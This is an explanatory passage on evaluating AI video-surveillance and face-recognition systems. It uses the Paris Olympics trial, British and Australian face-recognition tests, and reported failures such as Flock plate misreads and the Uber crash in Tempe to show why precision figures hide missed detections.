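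Undercounting makes such a threshold more dangerous. If the software misses a fifth of the people, it will report 5 people per square metre only when the true density is 6.25. The Australian guidance quoted earlier warns that people often lose control and fall at densities above 6. An operator could lower the threshold to compensate, but only after measuring how many people the software misses with that camera.

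### How many alerts were correct

The table gives the main counts of correct and false alerts. SNCF's figures for people in prohibited areas cover six events, including the Olympics.

| Operator and period | Event type | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| SNCF, Olympics | Crowd density | 5 | 0 | 100% |
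| RATP, Olympics | Prohibited area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| SNCF, six events | Prohibited area | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 102 | 168 | 38% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% |

The police and RATP had very similar precision for density alerts, even though the police used mostly temporary outdoor cameras and RATP used permanent ones in stations. SNCF's perfect score is based on only five alerts, so it is limited evidence of high precision. If the true precision were only 55%, all five alerts would still be correct about 5% of the time.

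One incident can produce many alerts. RATP allowed a camera to repeat the same alert after 30 seconds, so a single camera filming one persistent crowd could in principle have produced all 346 of RATP's density alerts in under three hours. If the software judges one long-lasting crowd correctly, that success may be counted dozens of times. The figures would be easier to interpret if the operators had also reported the number of separate incidents.

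Precision would also fall where real events are rarer, as with the weapon detector in the earlier example, and the Games drew unusually large crowds. RATP had 41 false density alerts in 20 days of operation, or about two a day. If ordinary days produced a tenth as many correct alerts and the same number of false ones, precision would fall from 88% to about 43%. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because some false density alerts may also occur only when the crowd is fairly large.

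An average over all event types is even harder to interpret. The Comité d'évaluation reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Only 38% of the abandoned-object alerts were correct, so reaching 80% overall would require at least 685 of the 714 prohibited-area alerts to be correct. But the table lists only 660 correct prohibited-area alerts for all six events together. The 80% and the 660 can't both be right if the operator counted alerts the same way each time. If the 660 is right, at most 78% of the alerts during the Olympics were correct.

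### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The committee distinguishes technical false alerts, in which the software misinterpreted the image, from operational ones, in which it worked as configured but nobody needed the alert. An alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks is a false alert of the operational kind, and the operators generally counted such alerts as correct.

During the Olympics, RATP considered only one of its 305 correct density alerts operationally useful, along with 11 of 1,222 correct alerts for prohibited areas and 2 of 42 for abandoned objects. In total, 14 of 2,085 alerts, including false ones, were useful, or about one in 150. RATP points out that it had exceptional numbers of staff in its stations during the Games, so someone was often already dealing with the situation.

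Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts, 102 were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning or maintenance equipment. SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant. Better object recognition would not fully solve this problem, because the software would also need information about which objects belong in the station. It couldn't recognise individuals, so it might treat a stranger standing next to an abandoned bag as the owner. It sometimes classified seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, as objects, an error the committee considers more serious.

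The police reported 431 alerts of all types during the Paralympics, 45 of them false. They say 55 were useful and led the control room to act. Yet the committee attributes only one police intervention in the whole trial to the software, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, so most of those actions must not have involved an intervention. SNCF had seven interventions, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room and calls all of them operational interventions, but the committee says only a few led to one.

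In one of the SNCF cases, an operator responding to an alert saw someone on the Eurostar tracks at Gare du Nord. SNCF said the person had gone under a locomotive. Police later caught the person further along. An accident there could have killed someone and stopped international trains for hours. The system may have been valuable even with few interventions, but there were too few to estimate how many accidents it might prevent.

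The software was most useful where there were too few staff to watch the whole area but enough to respond quickly. At Vaires-sur-Marne it monitored a large uninhabited area across the river, where officers on bicycles could reach an intruder fairly quickly. SNCF avoided stations where nobody could respond in time and those near the Stade de France, which already had many officers. This was a sensible use of the equipment, but the trial therefore left out some of the stations where one would most expect dense crowds.

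### Why recall is unknown

To calculate recall, the operators would have needed to know how many real events the software missed. For the police density alerts, it is

359/(359 + misses).

Recall was 100% if the software missed nothing and 50% if it missed 359 events, with precision at 90% either way. These cases would look the same in the alert log, because an event that produces no alert leaves no entry. To measure recall, someone has to look for events in the video, or a sample of it, independently of the software. The committee asked for such sampling several times, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. The police said they lacked the time and resources.

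SNCF compared its records with incidents that staff had reported to the control room. It found none that cameras set up for that type of event should have caught but missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only incidents that people noticed and reported, and the software is mainly meant to find those that people overlook.

SNCF also investigated overcrowding at Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, during the Olympics. None of the cameras it had set up to measure density could have detected the problem, given their fields of view. SNCF used density detection in only 50 camera views during the Games, although its network had 11,000 cameras. The event doesn't count against the software's accuracy in the views it analysed, but from the passengers' point of view, the system still missed it. Even if SNCF's five correct density alerts came from separate incidents and it missed no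 others, the system as a whole caught only five of six.

To catch the failure at Gare de Lyon, a tester would have had to compare the places where crowds could form with the parts of the station that the configured cameras covered. More rendered images or a better counting model could not have prevented the failure.

A small check at Vaires-sur-Marne shows how an operator can look for intrusions that the software missed. During a visit at the Paralympics, committee members learned that the software had detected two police patrols entering the prohibited area. They asked whether any other patrols had gone in. The police had not checked, but then did so and found none. The software had therefore caught both known intrusions. Two cases are weak evidence, however, because a system that caught only 22% of intruders would catch both about 5% of the time.

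The software's quality cannot be judged from a lack of alerts, and crowd movements are the clearest example. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics and only one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. The police received two during the Paralympics, neither false. The committee lists crowd movements among the event types with satisfactory results in one passage, but calls the results uncertain in a more detailed one. The second judgement fits the evidence better. SNCF also found that the software could mistake a group walking calmly in one direction for a sudden movement.

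### Staging events to measure misses

The committee would have liked the operators' staff to stage events such as leaving a bag, entering a prohibited area or simulating the start of a fire. It would then have known the time and place of every event and could have counted the misses directly, as researchers can in face recognition trials with planted volunteers. RATP also wanted to simulate crowd movements, but it had no direct access to the supplier because the interior ministry ran the contract.

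Even a small number of staged events would have been informative. If staff had left 30 bags in different places and the software had detected all of them, they could have been 95% confident that it would detect at least 90% of bags left in similar conditions. They would have needed to repeat the test at night and at busy times. The software usually recognised luggage correctly when the area around it was empty, but that is rare in a station, so results from an empty hall would have been much too favourable.

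Nobody can safely stage a crowd at 6 people per square metre, so staff could instead count people by hand in recorded video. They could choose moments when crowds were likely, such as the half hour after a concert, whether or not there had been an alert. RATP kept the trial's video for only 24 hours, so its staff would have had to do this quickly.

### Cannes before and after

At the Cannes festival, Videtics's software produced more alarms than people could check. It generated 37,194 from 17 cameras over 13 days, an average of one every 30 seconds, day and night, for a single police officer on each shift.

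Officers processed 25,639 of the alarms and sent nobody to the scene for any of them. They could not process the other 11,555, nearly a third of the total, because there were too many. A few of those may have been important, but the results for the processed alarms make this unlikely. The system worked only for detecting people entering prohibited areas and movement in the wrong direction, and all the people it found in prohibited areas were security staff.

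The weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses. It also failed to detect some of the guns that police officers were carrying, particularly those held close to the body. The officers unintentionally provided a test with real weapons, since their colleagues knew they were armed and could tell when the detector had missed a gun.

For the later events, the city chose fixed cameras mounted lower, with a resolution suited to the software. It also raised the alert thresholds, worked more closely with Videtics and gave staff a better workstation. At the Christmas market, which lasted long enough for repeated adjustments to the settings, the software detected the guns of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed at the festival. It also detected toy pistols. The only alarm that officers went to check came from an unsharpened katana, a Japanese sword, won at a fairground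 stall.

The software detected the soldiers' guns, which suggests that its recall improved, since a higher threshold alone would have made detection less likely. The drop in alarms is weaker evidence of improvement, because raising the threshold reduces alarms even if the software gets no better at distinguishing weapons from other objects. The committee gives no alarm counts for the later events, and the city changed the cameras, settings and working methods together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The software still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

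Some mistakes came from how the systems were set up rather than from difficult images. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, the rule for detecting movement in the wrong direction had the directions reversed, and Videtics corrected it too late for the race. At a music awards ceremony, poor coordination with the organisers led to unsuitable alert zones. A short rehearsal with a few people walking through each zone could probably have revealed both problems.

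The software detected falls and fires poorly in both Paris and Cannes. While setting up their cameras, the Paris police found that it confused people on the ground with any object of similar size, and they did not use fall detection during events. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person. Car lights, illuminated signs and sunlight reflecting off fountains set off fire alerts.

### Neither adoption nor abandonment

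The people who used the system were more favourable than might be expected from the counts. Five of six SNCF video operators wanted the trial to continue, and Cannes officers who had found the system discouraging at the festival were satisfied after the later events. A Paris police officer told the committee during the Olympics that the system was perhaps the future, but not the present. Their support is useful evidence about workload and convenience, but operators can't judge how many events they missed.

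The committee left the decision about the system's future to politicians. It said that a trial with so few products, centred on such an exceptional event, could not settle the general value of AI in video surveillance. Soon afterwards, two members of the Senate's law committee, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), reviewed the evidence in *Rapport d'information*. They found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended extending the trial with changes, including a clearer evaluation and more freedom for operators to choose and set up the software.

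The first trial ended on 31 March 2025. A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps revived it until 31 December 2027, according to a summary in an opposition amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. A member of its law committee warned while considering that law that time had run short in 2024, notably for algorithmic video.

Within months the government sought a further extension in a public-order bill known as RIPOST. According to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, de La Gontrie objected that the system did not work for crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, who had headed the Paris police during the trial, called it an indispensable tool. In the lower house, Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues tried to keep the 2027 end date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system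 was effective. The published figures support their claim that evidence is lacking, but don't show that the system is ineffective for every type of event.

The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) lists the extension and widening of the trial as article 19. The government's amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, moves the end date from 2027 to 31 December 2030. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that opposes the system, reports in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the Constitutional Council upheld almost the entire law. The bill became law on 18 August 2026 and extended the trial to the end of 2030, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026).

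The new law also allows the software in and around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious injury, even when no event is taking place. For sites under permanent threat, the Constitutional Council limited each authorisation to three months, but the authorities can renew it. At such sites, operators would have time to calibrate cameras in rain and darkness as well as fine weather, and to stage enough test incidents to measure recall.

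## Face recognition trials in moving crowds

Nobody knows how many events the software missed in the French trial, because the operators rarely staged any. Testers of live face recognition can measure misses more easily by putting volunteers' photographs on the list of people to look for, then having the volunteers walk past the camera. If the volunteers pass 100 times and the system recognises them 89 times, it has missed 11.

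Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software finds each face in the video, turns it into a list of numbers, and scores its similarity to each photograph on the watchlist. If the highest score is above a threshold, an officer receives an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

British police use two measures of accuracy. The true recognition rate, or recall, is how often the system correctly alerts when someone on the watchlist passes the camera. The false-alert rate is the share of passers-by who set off an alert although they aren't on the list. When few passers-by are on the list, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) can be low even if the false-alert rate is tiny. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the false-alert rate should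 usually be below 1 in 1,000, and a force can measure the true recognition rate only by planting known people, such as its own officers, in the crowd.

### Four thousand walks past the camera

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, the face recognition software made by the Japanese company NEC and used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies that supply film extras. In July and August 2022 they joined the crowds at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff, where about 132,000 other people walked towards the cameras. Each volunteer made about ten passes. Staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each pass, so the laboratory had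 a record of every time the system should have recognised a volunteer.

The laboratory kept the volunteers off the live watchlist to avoid disrupting the police operation. It saved the video and later ran it through the software against two lists. The first contained the volunteers and 178,000 police custody photographs, and any pass by a volunteer without a correct match counted as a miss. The second contained only the custody photographs, so any match for a volunteer was a false alert. The laboratory could therefore measure the miss rate and the false alert rate from the same 4,000 or so passes.

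The list of 178,000 was about 20 times as long as any the police had used, which made false alerts common enough to count. The false-alert rate is roughly proportional to the length of the list, so the laboratory then scaled it down for shorter lists. The last column below shows the scaled result for a list of 10,000 and a day with 30,000 passers-by.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts, list of 178,000 | Expected false alerts per day, list of 10,000 |
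|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 to 1 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 4 |
| 0.60, accepting poorer views of faces | 89% | 0.30% | 5 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 8 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 19 |

The laboratory's main result is 89% recognition at a threshold of 0.60, with one false alert for every 6,000 people. The laboratory reached 89% only after relaxing the rules for which faces the software would process in the London video. It chose those settings on the same footage it used to measure accuracy, so the result may be slightly better than the police would get on a new street.

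Lowering the threshold to 0.56 would have identified more of the volunteers, but the extra false alerts fell disproportionately on Black volunteers. At that setting, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, 22 of whom were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes.

The lowest false-alert figures are less certain than they look. If the 4,000 passes without a false alert had been independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.075%, or about 0.004% for a list of 10,000. They weren't independent, because someone who resembles a person on the list will resemble them on every walk. At 0.60, with the relaxed settings, seven volunteers produced all 12 false alerts. If each volunteer counts as one observation instead of ten, the limit for a list of 10,000 is ten times as high, at about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400.

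### Short people on a busy day

Crowding reduced recognition. When more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, the system recognised 85% of the volunteers, compared with 91% when there were fewer.

The average loss was modest, but some people fared much worse. On the busiest day, the system recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 1.7 m but only 77% of shorter volunteers, probably because the people in front hid more of their faces. Age may also have contributed, because the police cadets, all aged 18 or under, attended only on that day. Repeating the test with short adults in a dense crowd would separate the two explanations.

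During the Cardiff test, the cameras failed when the temperature reached 33°C, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in the new picture were smaller and turned further from the camera, and recognition fell significantly. Accuracy returned to its earlier level when the laboratory reran the video with settings that accepted such faces. Probably nobody would have noticed the problem without the volunteers.

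The test conditions were favourable. All five days were sunny, and the laboratory asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. The watchlist photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day as the walks, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Compressing the saved video may have lowered accuracy a little, but a wanted person on a wet evening would probably still be harder to recognise than these volunteers.

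### The same walks, with different software

The laboratory has since used the footage to test a second product. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a recognition rate of 89% at a threshold of 55, with one false alert per 5,700 people for a list of 18,000. At a threshold of 63, there were no false alerts and the recognition rate was 83%. These thresholds are on a different scale from NEC's.

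The two products have the same average, but their results on individual days differ.

| Day in 2022 | Estimated crowd | NEC | Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 24,000 | 90% | 84% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street | 35,000 | 91% | 91% |
| 16 July, Oxford Street | 38,000 | 83% | 85% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 28,000 | 89% | 93% |
| 13 August, Cardiff | 7,000 | 94% | 91% |

Both products did badly on 16 July, the most crowded day, which fits the explanation that people were blocking the camera's view of one another. On 7 July, Corsight had its worst result, while NEC did slightly better than its average on the same video of the same people. Something in that day's footage seems to have caused problems for Corsight but not for NEC, much as unusual camera angles affect some image classifiers more than others. The differences are only a few points and could be partly due to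 chance, but a force that changed supplier could not assume that the new product would struggle in the same conditions as the old one.

Reusing footage makes the comparison between products fair and cheap. But because both official tests use the same footage from five sunny days, neither shows how the products perform in rain or darkness.

### Cardiff, 2017

In *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) studied an early British deployment of the technology, from the Champions League football final in June 2017 to March 2018. For the final, the police put about 1,200 photographs on their watchlists and installed cameras on four vans and at fixed sites, including the airport and the main railway station.

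Nearly all the alerts were false. Police figures reproduced by The Verge Today list 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false and 173 correct, a precision of 7%. Davies and colleagues, who worked partly from the operators' logbooks, put the precision at 3%. Their figure is probably too low, because the outcome of about a quarter of the old software's alerts was unknown from the logs. In both counts, a correct alert is one that the operator judged correct.

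One cause was that some of the watchlist photographs came from social media or surveillance cameras and showed people smiling, squinting or holding their heads at an angle. The threshold was also low, at 0.55.

Davies and colleagues also describe three problems with the cameras and computers:

- In fading light, the cameras compensated by raising their sensitivity, which added noise to the picture and made faces harder to detect and analyse.
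- When frames were full of people, the system lagged, froze and crashed.
- The operators had to choose each camera's direction and zoom without specific guidance, and judged them by whether the software was drawing boxes around faces.

Zooming out covers more of the street but gives the software less detail of each face. On the first day, the software accepted a face only if there were at least 80 pixels between the eyes. Adults' eyes are about 6.3 cm apart, so at that setting a picture 1,920 pixels wide would cover only 1.5 m of the street, barely enough for two or three people side by side. On the second day, the police lowered the minimum to 40 pixels, which would double the width to 3 m.

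To stop the system from freezing, the police also reduced the amount of video it analysed. At first it analysed up to 10 faces in each of 30 frames per second, or 300 faces a second. By late November 2017 the limit was 5 faces in each of 10 frames, or 50 a second, and NEC later recommended 20. The limit's effect depends on how the software selects faces. If it picked 5 out of 20 at random in every frame, it would almost certainly analyse a person who stayed in view for three seconds, but if it always picked the largest faces, it might never analyse someone at the back of a dense crowd.

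To measure such misses, the police put photographs of their own officers on a separate watchlist, since they could know when an officer had been near a camera. But the record-keeping deteriorated after the final, and the researchers had to drop those matches from the later events. The 2022 test solved this problem with barcode scans. Davies and colleagues ran a small trial with known people during a rugby international in March 2018. It suggested that the system could recognise at least 76% of them, though they call this a very rudimentary indication. Clothing and accessories that covered part of the face reduced accuracy.

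### What changed after the final

NEC supplied a new algorithm in October 2017, and precision rose to 46% at the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018. By then the police had also raised the threshold to 0.59, switched to good custody photographs and gained experience with the settings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new algorithm alone. Higher precision also doesn't mean that the system found more of the people on the list. When the police tried a threshold of 0.60 at an Elvis festival, the system produced so few matches that they lowered it again.

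South Wales Police lost a court case in 2020, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. It announced the cameras' return in April 2023, after independent testing, according to ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). Mansfield compares the 2022 results with those of earlier versions of NeoFace, which recognised about 72% of people and raised a false alert for 1 in 1,000, using lists of 2,000 to 4,000 entries. After adjusting for list length, false alerts had become roughly 20 times rarer, while misses had fallen from 28% to 11%.

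### Nine errors in 1.4 million scans

False alerts are now so rare that police forces can publish impressive figures without measuring missed matches. The Western Australia Police Force ran a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. Its *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 face scans and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. It gives the error rate as 0.00065% and calls this a high level of accuracy.

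That percentage is the number of false alerts divided by the number of scans:

9/1,380,882 = 0.00065%.

Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives

9/292 = 3.1%.

Both are correct. The first is close to the risk that a passer-by will set off a false alert, although it counts people again each time the cameras scan them. The second is the chance that an alert is wrong, which matters more to an officer about to stop someone. A precision of 97% is excellent, and far higher than in 2017. But the force does not report how many people on the list walked past unrecognised, and neither percentage would change if there had been hundreds.

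The settings that kept false alerts so low may also have caused the system to miss some people on the list. The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial* reports that the list had more than 4,000 people. Based on the National Physical Laboratory's results, a threshold of 0.60 would be expected to produce about 90 false alerts for a list of 4,000 and this many scans, ten times as many as the police recorded. The crowds were different, which could explain some of the gap, but the police also say they used a conservative threshold. In the British test, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 with the same settings removed every false alert and reduced recognition from 85% to 79%. If the Australian system also recognised 79%, its 283 correct alerts would imply about 75 misses.

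Three deployments at the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, show how hard it is to interpret alert counts alone. The cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, or about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 at the other deployments. People on the watchlist may be less likely to attend the show. But the cameras also scanned about six times as many faces per deployment as elsewhere, so the system may have missed more people because they were hidden in the crowd or because the software couldn't keep up. Crowding reduced performance in the 2022 test by much too little to explain the difference, so lower attendance by people on the watchlist is more likely. Planting a few dozen volunteers in the crowd could have tested whether the system was missing people.

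The trial now moves to an internal evaluation, which will examine system performance.

### One alert in six months

British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, began a six-month trial on London station concourses on 11 February 2026. The force also uses NEC's software and cites the National Physical Laboratory's test as evidence of the software's accuracy. But the laboratory filmed outdoors in summer sunshine, so its 89% figure may not apply to a station concourse in February.

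The force says it will fully assess the trial when it ends. The results so far come from information obtained by journalists at Liberty Investigates. According to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the system scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and produced one alert, which was false.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a trial of almost the same size, with cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. This trial also had one false alert but led to 173 arrests.

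| Trial | Faces or passers-by | False alerts | Share of scans or passers-by | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3% |
| London stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |
| Croydon | over 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | under 1%, if each arrest followed an alert |

The station trial found nobody, yet on Western Australia's chosen measure it did three times as well as Western Australia's own trial and as well as Croydon. A system that detected no faces at all would score even better, because the measure does not penalise missed matches.

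The system may have given no correct alerts because almost nobody on the watchlist walked past, or because it missed those who did. If it recognised 80% of people, the chance of missing two in a row would be only 4%, so probably no more than one or two passed. If it recognised only 20%, about 13 could have passed with a 5% chance of it missing them all. The force told reporters that it had started with a more limited watchlist, which supports the first explanation. But CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026) also reports that officers found people wanted by the courts during the trial without help from the cameras. If any of them were on the watchlist and had walked through the camera's view, the system missed them. The force could check this by comparing its arrest records with the watchlist and the video, which it keeps for 31 days.

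Other British deployments also fail to report missed faces. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives the numbers of faces seen, alerts and incorrect alerts for a trial at the port of Holyhead, but not the number of misses. There were no false alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. By the 3/n rule, that puts the false-alert rate below 0.04%, within the trial's target of 0.1%. At the trial's threshold of 0.64, the system in the 2022 test missed about a fifth of the volunteers in bright sunshine. One Holyhead session began at 8.24 on a November evening, after dark, so that miss rate may not apply to it.

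Measuring how often the system missed people would have added little to the station trial's cost of more than £320,000. Ten plainclothes officers, each walking past the camera once at every deployment, would have made 180 passes. With different officers each time and a recognition rate of about 80%, those passes would have been enough to estimate the rate to within about 6 percentage points. In August the force extended the trial to November and added Underground stations, beginning with Victoria, as British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced. Officers could make the same walks there at rush hour and at quiet times to measure how much crowding lowers the recognition rate.

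## Failures reported from systems in service

Reports of failures in everyday use can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, but they can't show how often a system fails, because successes rarely make the news and unnoticed misses go unreported. If a camera fails to detect 100 people who wander onto a railway and 99 of them walk off unharmed, the public will probably hear of one failure. False alarms are better documented because each one is logged.

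The causes are often uncertain too. The first explanation usually comes from a supplier or customer with money or a reputation at stake, and the video needed to check it may be missing. When the cause is reasonably clear, the failure can be matched to one of the four reasons that tests miss failures, which are a rare combination of conditions, a factor absent from the test, a metric that hides the error, and a fault outside the image.

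### Missiles seen from above

One widely quoted failure occurred in an experiment, not a system in service. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 article from the news site Defense One, describes a US Air Force program for recognising targets. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program first analysed data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

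The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence in its own answers, not its measured accuracy. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original angle, so the size of the drop is unknown. The misplaced confidence worried him more than the low accuracy. An operator who trusted the confidence figure would expect one wrong answer in ten and get seven or eight, and discarding low-confidence answers would have removed few of the errors.

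The new angle may not have been the only cause of the failure, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. In Hou and colleagues' synthetic crowds, moving from an oblique to an overhead view sharply raised a crowd counter's error, so the angle is a plausible cause. To isolate its effect, the Air Force could have pointed the original sensor straight down at a single missile.

Simpson blamed the training data, which suggests that it lacked the overhead view. Such gaps are hard to fill for military targets because the Air Force can't easily photograph another country's missiles from every side, whereas developers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians. Researchers therefore increasingly use synthetic images. The evidence is thin, consisting only of one officer's spoken summary, without the number of images or a description of earlier tests.

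### A gunman the cameras did not detect

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one student and wounding another before killing himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert, software that scans video from a school's existing cameras for guns, but it did not detect his.

Musa reported for CNN that district officials blamed the failure on the gunman's distance from the cameras, while the chief executive of Omnilert, the supplier, said the gun was not visible. Omnilert later told WPLN News that its software was not present in the area of the shooting because of how the district chose which cameras would use it.

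Each explanation has a different fix. If the gun was too far away, it covered too few pixels, and a closer camera or a longer lens would help. At the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a 20 cm handgun spans 20 pixels at 10 m and about 7 at 30 m. If the gun was hidden or outside the picture, the school needed a camera somewhere else. If a camera filmed the cafeteria but the software wasn't analysing its footage, the district could have connected that camera to the software.

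The system did detect the guns of arriving police officers, according to a district spokesman quoted by Gizmodo, so a complete breakdown is unlikely. But this doesn't show that the software would have recognised the student's gun at a distance, because the officers may have been closer to a camera or holding their guns more openly.

Omnilert's chief executive also said that if the system can see a weapon, it will typically detect it in less than a second, according to Fox Business' *Omnilert CEO talks AI and school safety*. This describes recall for visible guns. A school needs to know the recall for the whole building, which is

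share of incidents in which an analysed camera shows the gun × recall for visible guns.

If the cameras show the gun in 40% of incidents and the software detects 95% of visible guns, the system's overall recall is 38%. Perfect software would raise it only to 40%.

If the district's account is right, a test that varied the distance might have revealed the fault, but the supplier's account places the fault outside the image, where no test on pictures of guns could have revealed it. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had tried the system in that cafeteria. Someone could have mapped the places it didn't cover by carrying a replica gun through each room, outside school hours and with the police informed.

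Both explanations come from organisations that may be held responsible. NewsChannel 5 reports that an injured student has sued Omnilert and a second company, System Integrations. The lawsuit could reveal the camera positions and the video, which would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

### Misread number plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety cameras that read the plates of passing cars and alert officers when one matches a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. In 2023 and 2024, the system sent 1,427 alerts for stolen vehicles and felonies. The police found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,000, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026).

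Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions, and it blames the way Roseville used them. The city had older hardware, mounted higher and farther from the cars than the company recommends. It also filmed cars only from behind, to avoid recording drivers' faces. Height and distance seem to explain the errors better than the rear view does, because a car's rear plate carries the same characters as its front one. Doubling the distance halves the height of each character in the image, and an 8 and a 9 differ by a single short stroke. The cameras confused those two digits on one man's plate at least six times, and continued to misread it after he removed a plate cover.

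The supplier's figure is also less impressive than it sounds. A standard Californian plate has seven characters, so if the software reads each correctly 96% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole plate right in

0.96⁷ = 75%

of cases. A quarter of the plates would contain an error even under conditions close to the company's optimum.

The cameras can misread only a small share of plates and still produce 71% false alerts, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose the cameras read a million plates and misread 5% of them, or 50,000. If one misread in 200 matches a plate on the list, there will be 250 false alerts. If the cameras also correctly identify 100 wanted cars, 250 of the 350 alerts, or 71%, will be false.

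The alert figures therefore can't show how much harm the camera positions did. To measure it, the police would need to have a person read a random sample of passing plates and compare the results with the software's readings. If the software read about 75% of plates correctly, a sample of 400 would measure its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with a camera at the recommended height and distance would test Flock's explanation directly.

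Similar caution applies to other figures from the same records. Interia's *Policyjne kamery myliły tablice w 7 na 10 alertów. Protesty w USA* reports that 16 of 17 plates in one week's alerts in April 2025 were wrong. If the usual misread rate was still 71%, a week with 17 alerts would have at least 16 misreads about 2% of the time. Two years of records would contain one or two such weeks by chance, and those weeks are the most likely to be quoted.

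Interia also reports that the cameras missed cars that police were looking for, including some linked to burglary suspects. There is a count of the false alerts but only examples of the misses, as in the French trial. Flock proposed new camera settings and software changes and says performance has improved greatly, but the police have not confirmed this.

Flock's 96% figure counts characters rather than plates or alerts, so it can hide errors. If the company is right about the camera positions, the conditions behind that figure didn't include those positions either. Roseville's officers have to verify each alert before acting, and the department knows of no wrongful stops. In Los Angeles, by contrast, an internal police audit found that officers had pulled over 161 innocent people in two months, Sims reports in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*. A primary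 cause was outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions. Such errors can occur even when a camera reads a plate perfectly, because the system may match the plate with an entry that someone should have deleted.

### How an Uber test car classified a pedestrian

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is much better documented. A self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board could read what the software had recorded, whereas Kidd and Spivey could see only whether cars braked for reflective clothing. According to the board's 2019 report, the car's radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her in time, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

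| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Along the road |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between none and along the road |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the road |
| 1.5 | Other | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go next. Whenever the classification changed, it ignored those positions and started again. It also assumed that anything classified as "other" was stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly ignored the earlier positions that would have shown this.

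The system had a category for pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing, as Herzberg was. This is close to having no category for what was in front of the car. The fault was in this rule, and better pictures would not have changed it. Darkness was not the main problem for the software either, since radar and lidar don't need daylight.

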